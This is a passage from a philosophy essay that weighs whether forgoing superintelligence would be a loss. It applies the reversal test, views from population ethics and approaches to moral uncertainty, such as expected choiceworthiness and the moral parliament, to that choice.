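One experiment they cite involved electricity customers in California, some with reliable service and others with frequent interruptions. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted what the other group had.

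Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect the same bias in moral judgments. They apply it to a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence.

1. Ask whether raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If lowering it would be bad as well, explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
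4. If nobody can give a good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

The test works because a quantity such as intelligence can take many values, and only a few of them can be local peaks, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a strange coincidence if humanity were already at one of them, unless there were a good explanation. For example, evolution has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body, so a much larger or smaller heart would be worse.

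Bostrom and Ord apply the test to *Beyond Therapy*, a report from a presidential council on bioethics that Kass led. The council worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but it would not have favoured shorter lives. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think that if the council considers both shorter and longer maximum lifespans worse, it should explain why.

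For superintelligence, we have to change the quantity from human intelligence to machine intelligence. The table shows how three opponents of superintelligence might answer.

| What the opponent wants | AI less capable than today's | Somewhat better AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology of 2010 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Today's AI and nothing further | Worse | Worse | Worse |
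| Better tools but no superintelligence | Worse | Better | Worse |

Only the second opponent has to explain why today's level is the best. This would be hard, because machine intelligence is changing quickly and nothing has tuned its present level to human needs the way evolution tuned the heart. The first opponent passes the test because she thinks a move in the other direction would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord say Sandel may pass for the same reason, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

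The third opponent, whose position resembles Aguirre's, puts the peak between today's AI and superintelligence. She can explain this by saying that AI becomes more useful as it becomes more capable, until people can no longer control it. The step from today's AI to superintelligence is very large, and Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

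### The double reversal

Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who have an explanation. In it, a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy, which keeps everyone's intelligence where it was. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy when there was no poison, so enhancement seems to have been a good idea all along.

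We can construct a similar case for machines. Suppose that a defect gradually slows every computer chip, and engineers improve their AI programs just enough to compensate. Then somebody finds a repair for the chips, which would make AI slightly more capable than it is today. Few people would insist on keeping the defect. If this happened repeatedly, AI would eventually reach superintelligence, and Bostrom and Ord would ask which repair we should have refused.

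An opponent of superintelligence can reasonably answer that we should stop before the step at which people might lose control. She may not know exactly where that step is, but people walking in fog near a cliff also stop before they know where the edge is. Leaving the chips defective would not be absurd if repairing them might kill everyone. The test is therefore much weaker against someone who fears a sudden disaster than against someone who dislikes enhancement in general.

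### Transition costs, risk and attachment

Another explanation is that change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord mention that the United States might reasonably keep its old units even though the metric system is better. If AI replaced most human work within a few years, the loss of livelihoods and the political turmoil could be enormous. But the disruption would happen once, and the benefits of superintelligence might last for millions of years. Severe disruption is a reason to change slowly and compensate those who lose out, but it can justify never changing only if the benefits are small or the damage is permanent.

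An appeal to risk is a stronger reply. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, since things may turn out better than expected as well as worse. They add that greater intelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as pandemics. On their account, risk is a reason to hold back only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Jonas rejects that condition when humanity's existence is at stake, so the two sides disagree about how to treat risk, not just how large it is. An opponent who relies on risk should be willing to reconsider if it falls.

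People may also be attached to what already exists. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational. But they argue that a moral judgment has to be about what is best, not merely what the person judging happens to like.

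This reply works against mere fondness, but not against a principle such as Cohen's, which holds that we have a reason to keep existing valuable things. If he is right, it is no coincidence that the present looks better than changes in either direction, because its existence is part of the reason to keep it. Clarke (2016) also argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

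Bostrom and Ord do not claim to refute moral constraints that don't depend on consequences. Even if their test showed that superintelligence would improve the world, Habermas could still hold that one generation has no right to impose such a change on the next. Agar's claim that posthuman goods are worth little to us is more vulnerable to their test, because it is partly a judgment about which outcomes are better.

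### Humility about a permanent ban

According to Bostrom and Ord, anyone making such a decision is uncertain about both what will happen and how good it would be. Joy and Jonas use this uncertainty to argue against taking the risk, but it also applies to refusing. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, then we also cannot know what humanity would miss over a million years without one. Someone who thinks we are not wise enough to build superintelligence in 2026 needs a further argument that we never will be.

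Humility still favours waiting, because later generations can lift a ban but can't reverse extinction. This option value depends on people being able to change their minds. If a world government enforced the ban so effectively that nobody could ever challenge it, the ban would be nearly as irreversible as the launch it was meant to prevent.

Sandel and Kass can resist part of this objection, because they think the drive to mastery is wrong in itself. But people have been confidently wrong about morality before, and many once saw slavery as part of the natural order. Bioconservatives who call for humility about our power over nature should apply it to their own account of human nature too. They can reply that a superintelligence might fix one generation's values in place more firmly than any treaty, which is a good reason not to build one while people still disagree about what those values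 should be.

Humility therefore best supports a refusal that each generation can reconsider. Humanity might then forgo superintelligence permanently, as in Bostrom's scenario of repeated delays, without anyone claiming to know that a permanent refusal was right.

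## What remains of the charge without the total view

Refuting the total view is not enough to refute the curtailed-potential charge. Someone could deny that welfare simply adds up across lives and still think that humanity would lose a great deal by forgoing superintelligence, perhaps because future lives could be much better than ours, or because humanity would leave something important undone. To see how far the charge depends on adding up welfare, we can ask what other views imply about the same choice. We assume that superintelligence would be safe and that humanity would last a billion years without it, so that neither side can appeal to the danger of extinction.

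### Other ways of ranking populations

Impersonal views rank outcomes by how many people live in them and how well, without asking whether an outcome is worse for anyone in particular. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give formulas for three alternatives to the total view:

- **Average view:** The value of an outcome is its total welfare divided by the number of people.
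- **Critical-level view:** Each life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount c, so a life makes things better only if its welfare is above c. The total view is the special case where c is zero.
- **Diminishing-value view:** The value of an outcome is its average welfare times a multiplier. The multiplier rises with the number of people, but it rises more and more slowly and never passes a limit.

Suppose forgoing superintelligence leads to 10¹⁶ lives with 60 units of welfare each, and building it leads to 10³⁰ lives, all at 60 or all at 600. Zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. For the diminishing-value view, the table uses the multiplier N/(N + k), which reaches half its limit when the population N equals k. Each view has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

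| View | Forgo: 10¹⁶ lives at 60 | Build: 10³⁰ lives at 60 | Build: 10³⁰ lives at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| Critical level of 50 | 10¹⁷ | 10³¹ | 5.5 × 10³² |
| Critical level of 70 | −10¹⁷ | −10³¹ | 5.3 × 10³² |
| Diminishing value, k = 10¹⁵ | 54.5 | 60 | 600 |
| Diminishing value, k = 10²⁰ | 0.006 | 60 | 600 |

On the average view, forgoing superintelligence loses nothing if the extra lives would be no better than those on Earth. If they would be ten times as good, the future with superintelligence is ten times as good too. Population size doesn't matter, so ten minds at a welfare level of 600, with nobody else in existence, would be better than 10¹⁶ people at 60. The average view also implies that adding a person with a very good life can make the world worse, because other people's lives are even better. Parfit dismissed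 the view for this reason. Few philosophers hold it, but Pressman (2015) points out in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* that every theory in population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications.

The critical-level view still adds up lives, so it makes the loss small only if the critical level happens to be very close to the welfare of future lives. If those lives would be at 60, then with a critical level of 50, humanity loses almost as overwhelmingly by forgoing superintelligence as on the total view. With a critical level of 70, it avoids a huge harm. But a critical level of 70 also implies that the existence of 10³⁰ people at 60, who all have lives worth living, would be far worse than that of 10¹⁶ people in agony at minus 1,000.

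On the diminishing-value view, as on the sufficiency view, nearly everything depends on how soon value levels off, which k determines.

### A limit on useful numbers

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1989) proposed that once the number of people alive at one time reaches some threshold, adding more with the same average welfare and distribution does not make things better. Humanity may already have reached that threshold. If there were only a few tens of thousands of people, Adams wrote, we would probably think it good to increase our numbers. But there were already four billion, and he found it hard to see how the world would be better with more people "just to be vessels for additional happiness".

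This principle answers a large part of the charge. If a billion people at a time are enough, populating other galaxies with people who live equally well adds nothing. However, the principle concerns people alive at the same time, so a civilisation in space could still be better because it would outlast the Earth. It could also be better if its people lived better than people on Earth.

*Beyond Existential Risk* objects to an upper limit on the value of good lives because a larger hell always seems worse, so the badness of suffering has no matching limit. Parfit had already raised this problem. He imagined a civilisation on many planets where almost everyone has a wonderful life and one person in ten billion is wretched. If the value of the good lives is limited but the badness of the wretched ones is not, a large enough version of this civilisation is worse than nothing.

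Adams agreed that this conclusion is implausible, but he traced it to the treatment of suffering. He added a second principle, on which more people with the same average welfare and distribution do not make things worse either, as long as that average and distribution are "not too bad". Size therefore matters in a hell, which is too bad, but not in Parfit's civilisation on many planets. This preserves the limit but implies that adding a trillion wretched lives can leave the value of an outcome unchanged if enough happy lives are added with them, which anyone with suffering-focused values will reject.

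### What the rest of the universe contributes

The average view may not avoid the charge, even when future lives would be no better than ours. The table implied otherwise because it left out everyone humanity's choice cannot affect, such as past people and animals and any inhabitants of distant galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas call them the background population and show that including them can make the average view behave much like an additive one.

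Let the background contain Z individuals with average welfare c, and suppose that humanity adds N lives at welfare w. The average for the whole universe is then

c + N(w − c)/(Z + N).

When the background population Z is enormous, adding N lives hardly changes the denominator of the average. The average view's ranking therefore depends on N(w − c), where w is the average welfare of the added lives and c is the average welfare of the background. A critical-level view with c as its critical level adds up the same quantity, so the larger the background, the more closely the two views agree.

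Diminishing-value views converge in the same way, because a huge background population pushes the multiplier close to its limit, so only average welfare still matters. Many egalitarian views converge with prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives extra weight to gains for the badly off.

One egalitarian view ranks everyone from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. This view does not converge with any additive view. In a large enough universe, it can imply that adding one excellent life just below the best existing ones does harm that no number of even better lives could make up for, which Tarsney and Thomas think seems crazy.

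These results assume that the background population grows while its average welfare stays fixed or, for egalitarian views, while its entire distribution of welfare stays fixed. How large the background population must be depends on the outcomes being compared. Diminishing-value views have no general threshold, because the multiplier can keep rising almost in proportion to the population up to any chosen size. To apply the results, we also need to know how many others there are and how well they live.

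Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. With much less confidence, they suggest there may be many civilisations beyond our reach, because the universe seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part humanity could ever get to. The next table adds these groups to the example, assuming that their average welfare is zero and that new lives have a welfare of 60 whether or not humanity builds superintelligence.

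| Background population | Size | Average welfare if humanity forgoes | Average welfare if humanity builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Past humans | 10¹¹ | Just under 60 | Just under 60 |
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neurons in the cortex | 10¹³ | 59.9 | Just under 60 |
| Past mammals, unweighted | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 | Just under 60 |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.001 | Just under 60 |
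| A hundred civilisations of 10³⁰ lives each | 10³² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.6 |

If past vertebrates count equally, building superintelligence raises average welfare about 50,000 times as much as forgoing it, although the new lives are equally good either way. On the total view, the factor is 10¹⁴. The average and total views agree closely only if the background population is much larger than the 10³⁰ lives at stake, as in the last row. Even then, building raises the average welfare of the universe by just 0.6 units, though forgoing that gain is an enormous loss compared with anything else humanity could do.

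The results also depend on how well other beings live. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative, since most of them die young. For alien civilisations, they say "all bets are off". If a hundred alien civilisations had an average welfare of 100, adding 10³⁰ lives at 60 would lower the average of the universe to 99.6, and forgoing superintelligence would be better on the average view.

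Someone who likes the original verdict of the average view can try to shrink the background by counting simple animals for less. If a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests, the estimate for mammals falls to about 10¹⁶. In our example, forgoing superintelligence would then lead to an average of about 30 instead of 60. Weighting by lifespan and brain cells, or counting only humans, almost eliminates the loss. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even past humans outnumber present ones by more than ten to one. That matters for choices about the present generation, but a background of 10¹¹ makes almost no difference when humanity is choosing between 10¹⁶ lives and 10³⁰.

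Another way is to average only over the part of the universe that our actions can affect. This fits the intuition that the happiness of ancient people is irrelevant to what we should do now. But it abandons the simple idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It can also bring people with identical values into conflict. Suppose Ann creates one person with welfare of either 0 or −1, and Ben later creates either three people with welfare of 5 or one with welfare of 6. Ann's person lives in Ben's future only if she chooses −1.

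If Ann chooses 0, Ben ignores that life and creates one person at 6, so the average in Ann's future is 3. If she chooses −1, Ben creates three people at 5 to dilute the misery, and the average is 3.5. She therefore creates the worse life, although both of them would have preferred one person at 0 and three at 5 to this outcome.

Tarsney and Thomas conclude that the case for avoiding existential catastrophe relies less on additive theories than it seems to. In their example, the present generation has 10¹⁰ people with a welfare of 1 each, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from existing with a welfare of 2 each. If there is no background population, the average view implies that present people should give up about 2% of their welfare to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If there is a background population of 10²⁰ people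 with zero welfare, the same sacrifice is worth making to reduce that chance by one in a billion.

But the 10¹⁷ future people in this example could all live on Earth over a billion years, so humanity need not lose them by forgoing superintelligence. The charge depends on the larger populations in our table, which require a background that includes either animals on nearly equal terms or civilisations that nobody has observed. Accepting such a background also means giving up one of the main attractions of the average view. If a large background population has an average welfare of zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of wonderful ones, which is very close to the repugnant conclusion.

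### Lives far better than ours

The charge depends less on the number of people if superintelligence would make lives much better. On the average view, a tenfold improvement matters even without a background population. It can also matter on Adams's threshold view and on diminishing-value views where the Earth's population is already close to the limit.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) lists nine ways in which digital minds could gain more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these would allow more minds to exist, because software is easy to copy and a digital mind may need much less energy than a human body. These advantages matter greatly on the total view but do not make any single life better.

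Others affect the quality of a life. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and hunger and libido limit some of them, because our feelings evolved to help us reproduce, not to make us happy. Engineers could leave boredom and most pain out of digital minds. More speculatively, these minds might feel pleasures that humans can't. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, whereas no single meal improves them nearly as much, so natural selection may have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designed mind need not have this imbalance. Digital minds might also form deeper and longer friendships, understand more, and carry out more elaborate projects without losing motivation.

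How much better a life could be depends on the theory of welfare. If only satisfying preferences matters, a mind engineered to want nothing except that there be at least fourteen stars would always have what it wants, but few people would envy it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories exclude unreasonable preferences for this reason. They also expect digital minds to surpass us in friendship and knowledge, which other theories value. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious. But a welfare level of 600 is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether any life could be ten times as good as a very good human one.

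They write that, on many views that value creating good new lives, failing to create such minds would be an existential catastrophe. They also give Nicholas Agar's argument for the opposite conclusion. If these minds existed and could benefit so much more than we can, they would have an overwhelming claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to give up nearly everything. We could then have reason not to create them, even if the world would be better with them in it. Like Cohen's conservatism, this argument justifies accepting a loss but does not show that there is none.

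The comparison also assumes that life on the plateau stays at 60. Shulman and Bostrom think technology could greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in biological humans too, and would probably arrive either before mature machine intelligence or soon after. If people could develop this technology without superintelligence and raise their welfare to 300, the future with superintelligence would be only twice as good on the average view. Shulman and Bostrom add that radical changes to an existing person might destroy her identity or other things we value in human nature, so some improvements may be possible only for new minds.

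### Humanity as a shared project

Bostrom argued in 2013 that existential catastrophe would also be bad on several grounds that don't involve adding up welfare. He meant these grounds to apply to permanent stagnation as well as extinction, but some fit only extinction. For example, he suggests that if small and large genocides are wrong, killing everyone is probably wrong too, but this doesn't apply to forgoing superintelligence, because humanity kills nobody by deciding not to build it.

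He gives most space to Adams, who preferred not to compare futures by their welfare. Adams doubted that we can rank whole futures with entirely different people in them as better or worse overall. Instead, he based our concern for the future on a commitment to a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that human beings generally share. It includes building a more just and peaceful society, continuing artistic and cultural traditions, pursuing "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding", and hoping that our children and grandchildren will be able to care about descendants of their own.

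Bostrom infers that we have a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophe, since it would end this project or drastically curtail it. Extinction would clearly end it, but on a peaceful plateau people could go on writing music, reforming their institutions and raising children for a billion years.

The quest for knowledge is less certain to survive intact. If the aim is to keep investigating, as the word "endless" suggests, scientists on a plateau could do so for as long as they had good questions. But a complete understanding of the universe might require a superintelligence to work out the theory, or instruments that only a technologically mature civilisation could build, so anyone who seeks that understanding has a real complaint against forgoing superintelligence.

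Adams also held that continuity matters. He compared humanity's history to a person's life, whose shape matters to her as well as the quality of its moments. A future in which machines took over science and culture within a few years might contain more knowledge and beauty than a plateau, but continue the human project less faithfully. So his view could count against building superintelligence, depending on whether people would still take part in what followed.

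Adams thought that caring about the project is not morally optional. He contrasted his view with that of Bennett, who appealed to humanity's "great adventure" but did not regard continuing it as an obligation. Because Adams distrusted global rankings of outcomes, his view gives us a reason to continue the project but no measure of how much worse the world would be if we stopped.

Knutzen (2023) makes a related claim about value in *Unfinished Business*. He argues that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important work undone, which he contrasts with the welfare that future people would miss. Further cultural developments, he argues, could make human history more "collectively meaningful". Masny (2025) replies in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if collective meaning resembles the meaning of an individual life, it gives us substantially different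 reasons to prevent extinction.

Masny notes that on Knutzen's account extinction need not always be bad, for instance if humanity had already completed science. The same reasoning applies to a plateau. People lose little meaning by forgoing superintelligence if they can finish the important work without it. If they cannot, some of that work will stay undone, but this loss does not grow with the number of lives, because a theory of everything completes science once, whether 10¹⁶ people benefit from it or 10⁵².

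### Debts to the dead and wishes of the living

Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to preserve what our ancestors gave us and pass it on to later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong someone, because many people sacrificed their lives or health for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

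Their reply to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, states the principle more exactly. Finneron-Burns doubts that such a duty follows. Suppose a person makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that people wrong her if they then fail to promote that good.

Whether forgoing superintelligence would wrong past people therefore depends on what they were trying to make possible. A soldier who died so that later generations could live in freedom has no complaint if they live freely on Earth for a billion years. A doctor who ruined her health studying cancer might have a complaint if people could have used superintelligence to cure it and refused. Hardly anyone in the past made sacrifices so that digital minds could fill other galaxies. Those who did would have needed good evidence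 about technology that still doesn't exist to reasonably judge that their work would lead there. The duty to past people counts strongly against extinction, but it counts against forgoing superintelligence mainly where that would leave old human evils in place.

The charge could also rest on existing people's preferences. Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. He also thinks it plausible that most people would, after careful deliberation, support preventing one, even if future people had no say. That is easy to believe about extinction, but people on a comfortable plateau may already have exactly the life they want. If a well-informed majority chose to forgo superintelligence, the democratic argument would support their choice. The people who longed for it would still lose something, but they would be far fewer than the 10⁵² possible future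 lives that the total view counts.

In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the human species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons are likely to eventually come to favour a sooner end. If he is right about the partial reasons, they provide little objection to a plateau, because people are usually attached to the world they know. But a generation that had devoted itself to settling the stars could lose a great deal from a ban.

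### The verdicts side by side

The next table compares these views with the main ones from earlier sections. It still assumes that humanity would survive either way and that superintelligence would remain under control. The loss is astronomical only on views that add up welfare, or that give similar results because the background population is so large. Several other views still imply a serious loss, but on those views the quality of future lives or the value of unfinished work matters more than the number of people.

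| View | Is forgoing superintelligence a loss? | How large? | What does the answer turn on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Astronomical | Whether future lives would be good, and whether humanity needs superintelligence to create so many |
| Critical-level | Yes, if future lives are above the critical level | Astronomical, or an astronomical gain if they are below it | Where the critical level lies |
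| Average | Yes, if the new lives would raise the average by more than life on Earth does | From nothing to very large, or nearly as lopsided as on the total view | How good the new lives would be, and whether animals and aliens count in the average |
| Diminishing-value | Usually | Small to very large | How soon extra lives stop adding much |
| Adams's threshold | Not because fewer people live at one time | None, unless future lives would be better or history longer | Whether the Earth's population is above the threshold |
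| Narrow person-affecting | Yes, for people who exist anyway | Up to many centuries of life each | Whether they could get longer lives without superintelligence |
| Wide person-affecting | Yes | Astronomical if the benefits of existing add up | Whether those benefits add up |
| Suffering weighted more heavily than happiness | Depends on the future | Astronomical loss or astronomical gain | The ratio of happiness to suffering |
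| Happiness has no value of its own | Only if superintelligence would reduce suffering | As large as the suffering it would prevent | Which future contains less suffering |
| Sufficiency | Slight | Small | Whether ordinary progress gives nearly everyone enough |
| Goods relative to a species | Yes, for human goods such as health | Moderate | Whether posthuman goods and emulated human lives count |
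| Humanity as a shared project | Perhaps, for science | Adams gives no measure | Whether the aim is to continue the quest or complete it |
| Unfinished business | Yes, if people cannot finish the work themselves | Does not grow with the number of lives | Which work is important, and who has to do it |
| Duties to past people | Mostly not | Limited to what they made sacrifices for | What they reasonably hoped to make possible |
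| Existing people's preferences | For those who want superintelligence | Depends on how many want it and how much | What people would want after careful thought |

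## Choosing while unsure which view is right

Few people can be certain which view in that table is correct. Someone might find a person-affecting view the most convincing and still think there is a one in ten chance that the total view is true. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. Even a modest degree of belief in the total view may seem enough to make forgoing superintelligence wrong, because the loss would be astronomical if that view were true.

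Bostrom considers an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect. He argues that if we are unsure whether biodiversity matters for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good, we have reason to prefer that the event not happen. The same argument would apply to forgoing superintelligence if every plausible view implied either a loss or no difference. But on some views forgoing it would be a gain, so we need a rule for weighing theories that disagree.

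### Credences and stakes

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a prohibition on eating pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie, which she would enjoy most, although she is 60% sure this is wrong. If she chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams.

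Neither rule considers how much is at stake. Kira loses only a little pleasure by giving up the pie, but if animals matter, a pig loses its life. A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, takes this into account. For each theory, Kira scores how strongly it favours an option, multiplies the score by her credence in the theory, and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ,

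where p is her credence in a theory and c is the option's score on it. She would probably order the lentil curry. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this rule at book length. It treats moral doubt the way many people already treat doubt about facts, as when they lock a bicycle that nobody is likely to steal that day.

*Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) applies the same rule to theories that rank populations. In one of its cases, humanity can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population and half our quality of life. To start settlement, people now alive must give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. Greaves and Ord estimate that the total view favours settlement about a hundred million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Settlement therefore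 has the higher expected value for anyone whose credence in the total view is above about one in a hundred million.

The loss to existing people is limited because there are only so many of them. On the total view, the benefit grows with every new settler. The average and diminishing-value views also limit how bad settlement could be in this case. So for any credence in the total view above zero, a large enough population makes the overall ranking match the total view's ranking. Greaves and Ord say that the total view then "overpowers" its rivals.

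Critical-level views have no such ceiling, which complicates the result. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 70 should rank outcomes as if she had 50% credence in a critical level of 14. She should then count new lives at a welfare level of 60 as a large gain, although they would be a large loss if the critical level were 70.

### A calculation in three steps

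Suppose that humanity must either build superintelligence now or never build it. The numbers here are invented. If humanity builds it, each of the eight billion people alive would lose a tenth of a life on average, because the risk of dying outweighs the medical benefits. On the total view, building it would add 10³⁰ good lives in expectation, even after allowing for that risk.

Suppose someone has 90% credence in a person-affecting view and 10% in the total view. The expected loss on the person-affecting view is 0.9 × 8 × 10⁸, or about 7 × 10⁸ lives. The expected gain on the total view is 0.1 × 10³⁰, or 10²⁹ lives. Building superintelligence therefore has the higher expected value, although she is 90% sure that it makes things worse. This would change only if her credence in the total view fell below about one in 10²¹.

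Second, suppose she moves four percentage points from the person-affecting view to a suffering-focused one. Greaves and Ord point out that a rival theory can avoid being overpowered only if its objection also grows without limit as the population grows. They doubt that any serious candidate except critical-level views meets this condition. But their list of rivals omits suffering-focused views, which can meet it because a larger civilisation would probably contain more suffering.

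Suppose the suffering-focused view gives happiness no value, and one miserable life is as bad on that view as a thousand happy lives are good on the total view. Suppose also that humanity would cause no vast suffering without superintelligence. The table shows what each view contributes to the expected value of building superintelligence, in units of 10²⁸ lives. It omits the person-affecting view, whose contribution is too small to matter.

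| Share of future lives that are miserable | Total view, at 10% | Suffering-focused view, at 4% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| One in a thousand | +9.98 | −4 | +5.98 |
| One in a hundred | +9.8 | −40 | −30.2 |

In the second row, the two views have equally large stakes, and building comes out ahead only because she finds the total view more credible. The sum turns negative once more than about one life in 400 is miserable, and nobody can tell whether a real future would have more or fewer miserable lives than that. If humanity would cause even more suffering without superintelligence, the suffering-focused view would favour building too. Her small credence in the total view is no longer enough to decide the result, and the 86% she still gives to the person-affecting view has no effect on it.

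Third, both of these results assume a common scale, which is open to question. The scale is fairly natural for the first pair of views, because they agree about how good an extra year is for someone already alive and disagree only about who else counts. No such agreement supports the figure of a thousand for the suffering-focused view. With a figure of ten, the sum would stay positive even if one life in a hundred were miserable.

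Greaves and Ord show how arbitrary a scale can be by comparing four people at a welfare level of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The larger population is worse by 25 on the average view and better by 200 on the total view, so with equal credence in each it seems better overall. But the average view doesn't determine how its units compare with those of the total view. If we write its values as 50 million and 25 million, the smaller population seems better overall. Some philosophers conclude that we can't compare stakes across theories, in which case we can't calculate expected choiceworthiness.

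One response is to give every theory the same range of scores, from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. In the first step, forgoing superintelligence then scores 0.9 and building it scores 0.1, which reverses the result.

But this depends on which options set the scale. Suppose we set it by every choice humanity might ever face. The decision about superintelligence might then cover nearly the whole range of the total view but only 5% of the range of the person-affecting view. The total view would contribute 0.1 in favour of building and the person-affecting view only 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, against it, so building would win again. Greaves and Ord likewise find that overpowering is considerably harder on approaches of this kind but still possible on some.

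### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested another way to limit the influence of high stakes, which is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom called this "a kind of metaphor". A theory on which everything is enormously important gets no extra delegates for that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) take up the idea using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

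In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a group with 10% of the votes can then bargain, because the others want to avoid a 10% chance of an outcome they hate. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would soon find this out, but we can stipulate that imaginary ones do not.

If the only options are to build now or never build, ninety person-affecting delegates and ten totalists have little to bargain over, and the ninety vote to forgo superintelligence. But if a pause is also an option, all of them could vote for one that ends when superintelligence is much safer. The totalists lose almost nothing if humanity waits for decades, and the others would welcome better medicine once the risk has fallen. If four of the delegates were suffering-focused, they might trade their votes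 for strong protections for digital minds.

The parliament also has a serious defect, which Newberry and Ord trace to a well-known voting paradox. Suppose three views have equal numbers of delegates, who rank the options as follows.

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, expecting slow progress on safety | Build now | Pause | Permanent ban |
| Sufficiency | Pause | Permanent ban | Build now |
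| Suffering-focused, expecting a pause to cause conflict between rival AI systems | Permanent ban | Build now | Pause |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer building now to a pause, two thirds prefer a pause to a permanent ban, and two thirds prefer a permanent ban to building now. If they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes can determine what humanity does. Newberry and Ord note that the problem disappears if the parliament settles every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

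### Fanaticism

Many people also object that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical, because a theory they consider almost certainly false can determine everything they do. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates the problem with a donor who can give $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research that might let infinitely many blissful minds exist in the distant future. On the total view, the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of succeeding is only one in 10¹⁰⁰.

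A credence of 10% is not tiny, and Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least 1%. They compare acting on such a credence to insuring a house, and contrast it with giving your wallet to an unarmed mugger who promises any reward you name, on the slim chance that he has magical powers. They add that in their cases the total view overrides only mild preferences, since most people don't much care whether humanity settles space.

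That defence is weaker for superintelligence, because most people would mind a great deal about a launch that might kill them. In the first step of the example, the calculation would still favour building at a credence of only one in 10²⁰. Anyone who accepts the calculation at 10% but not at one in 10²⁰ has to explain where between those two credences the reasoning goes wrong.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% probability of working. This trade seems good, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that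 night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three flaws. On a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is worth making. On a timid theory, it is sometimes better to forgo an arbitrarily large gain than to accept a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory implies that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

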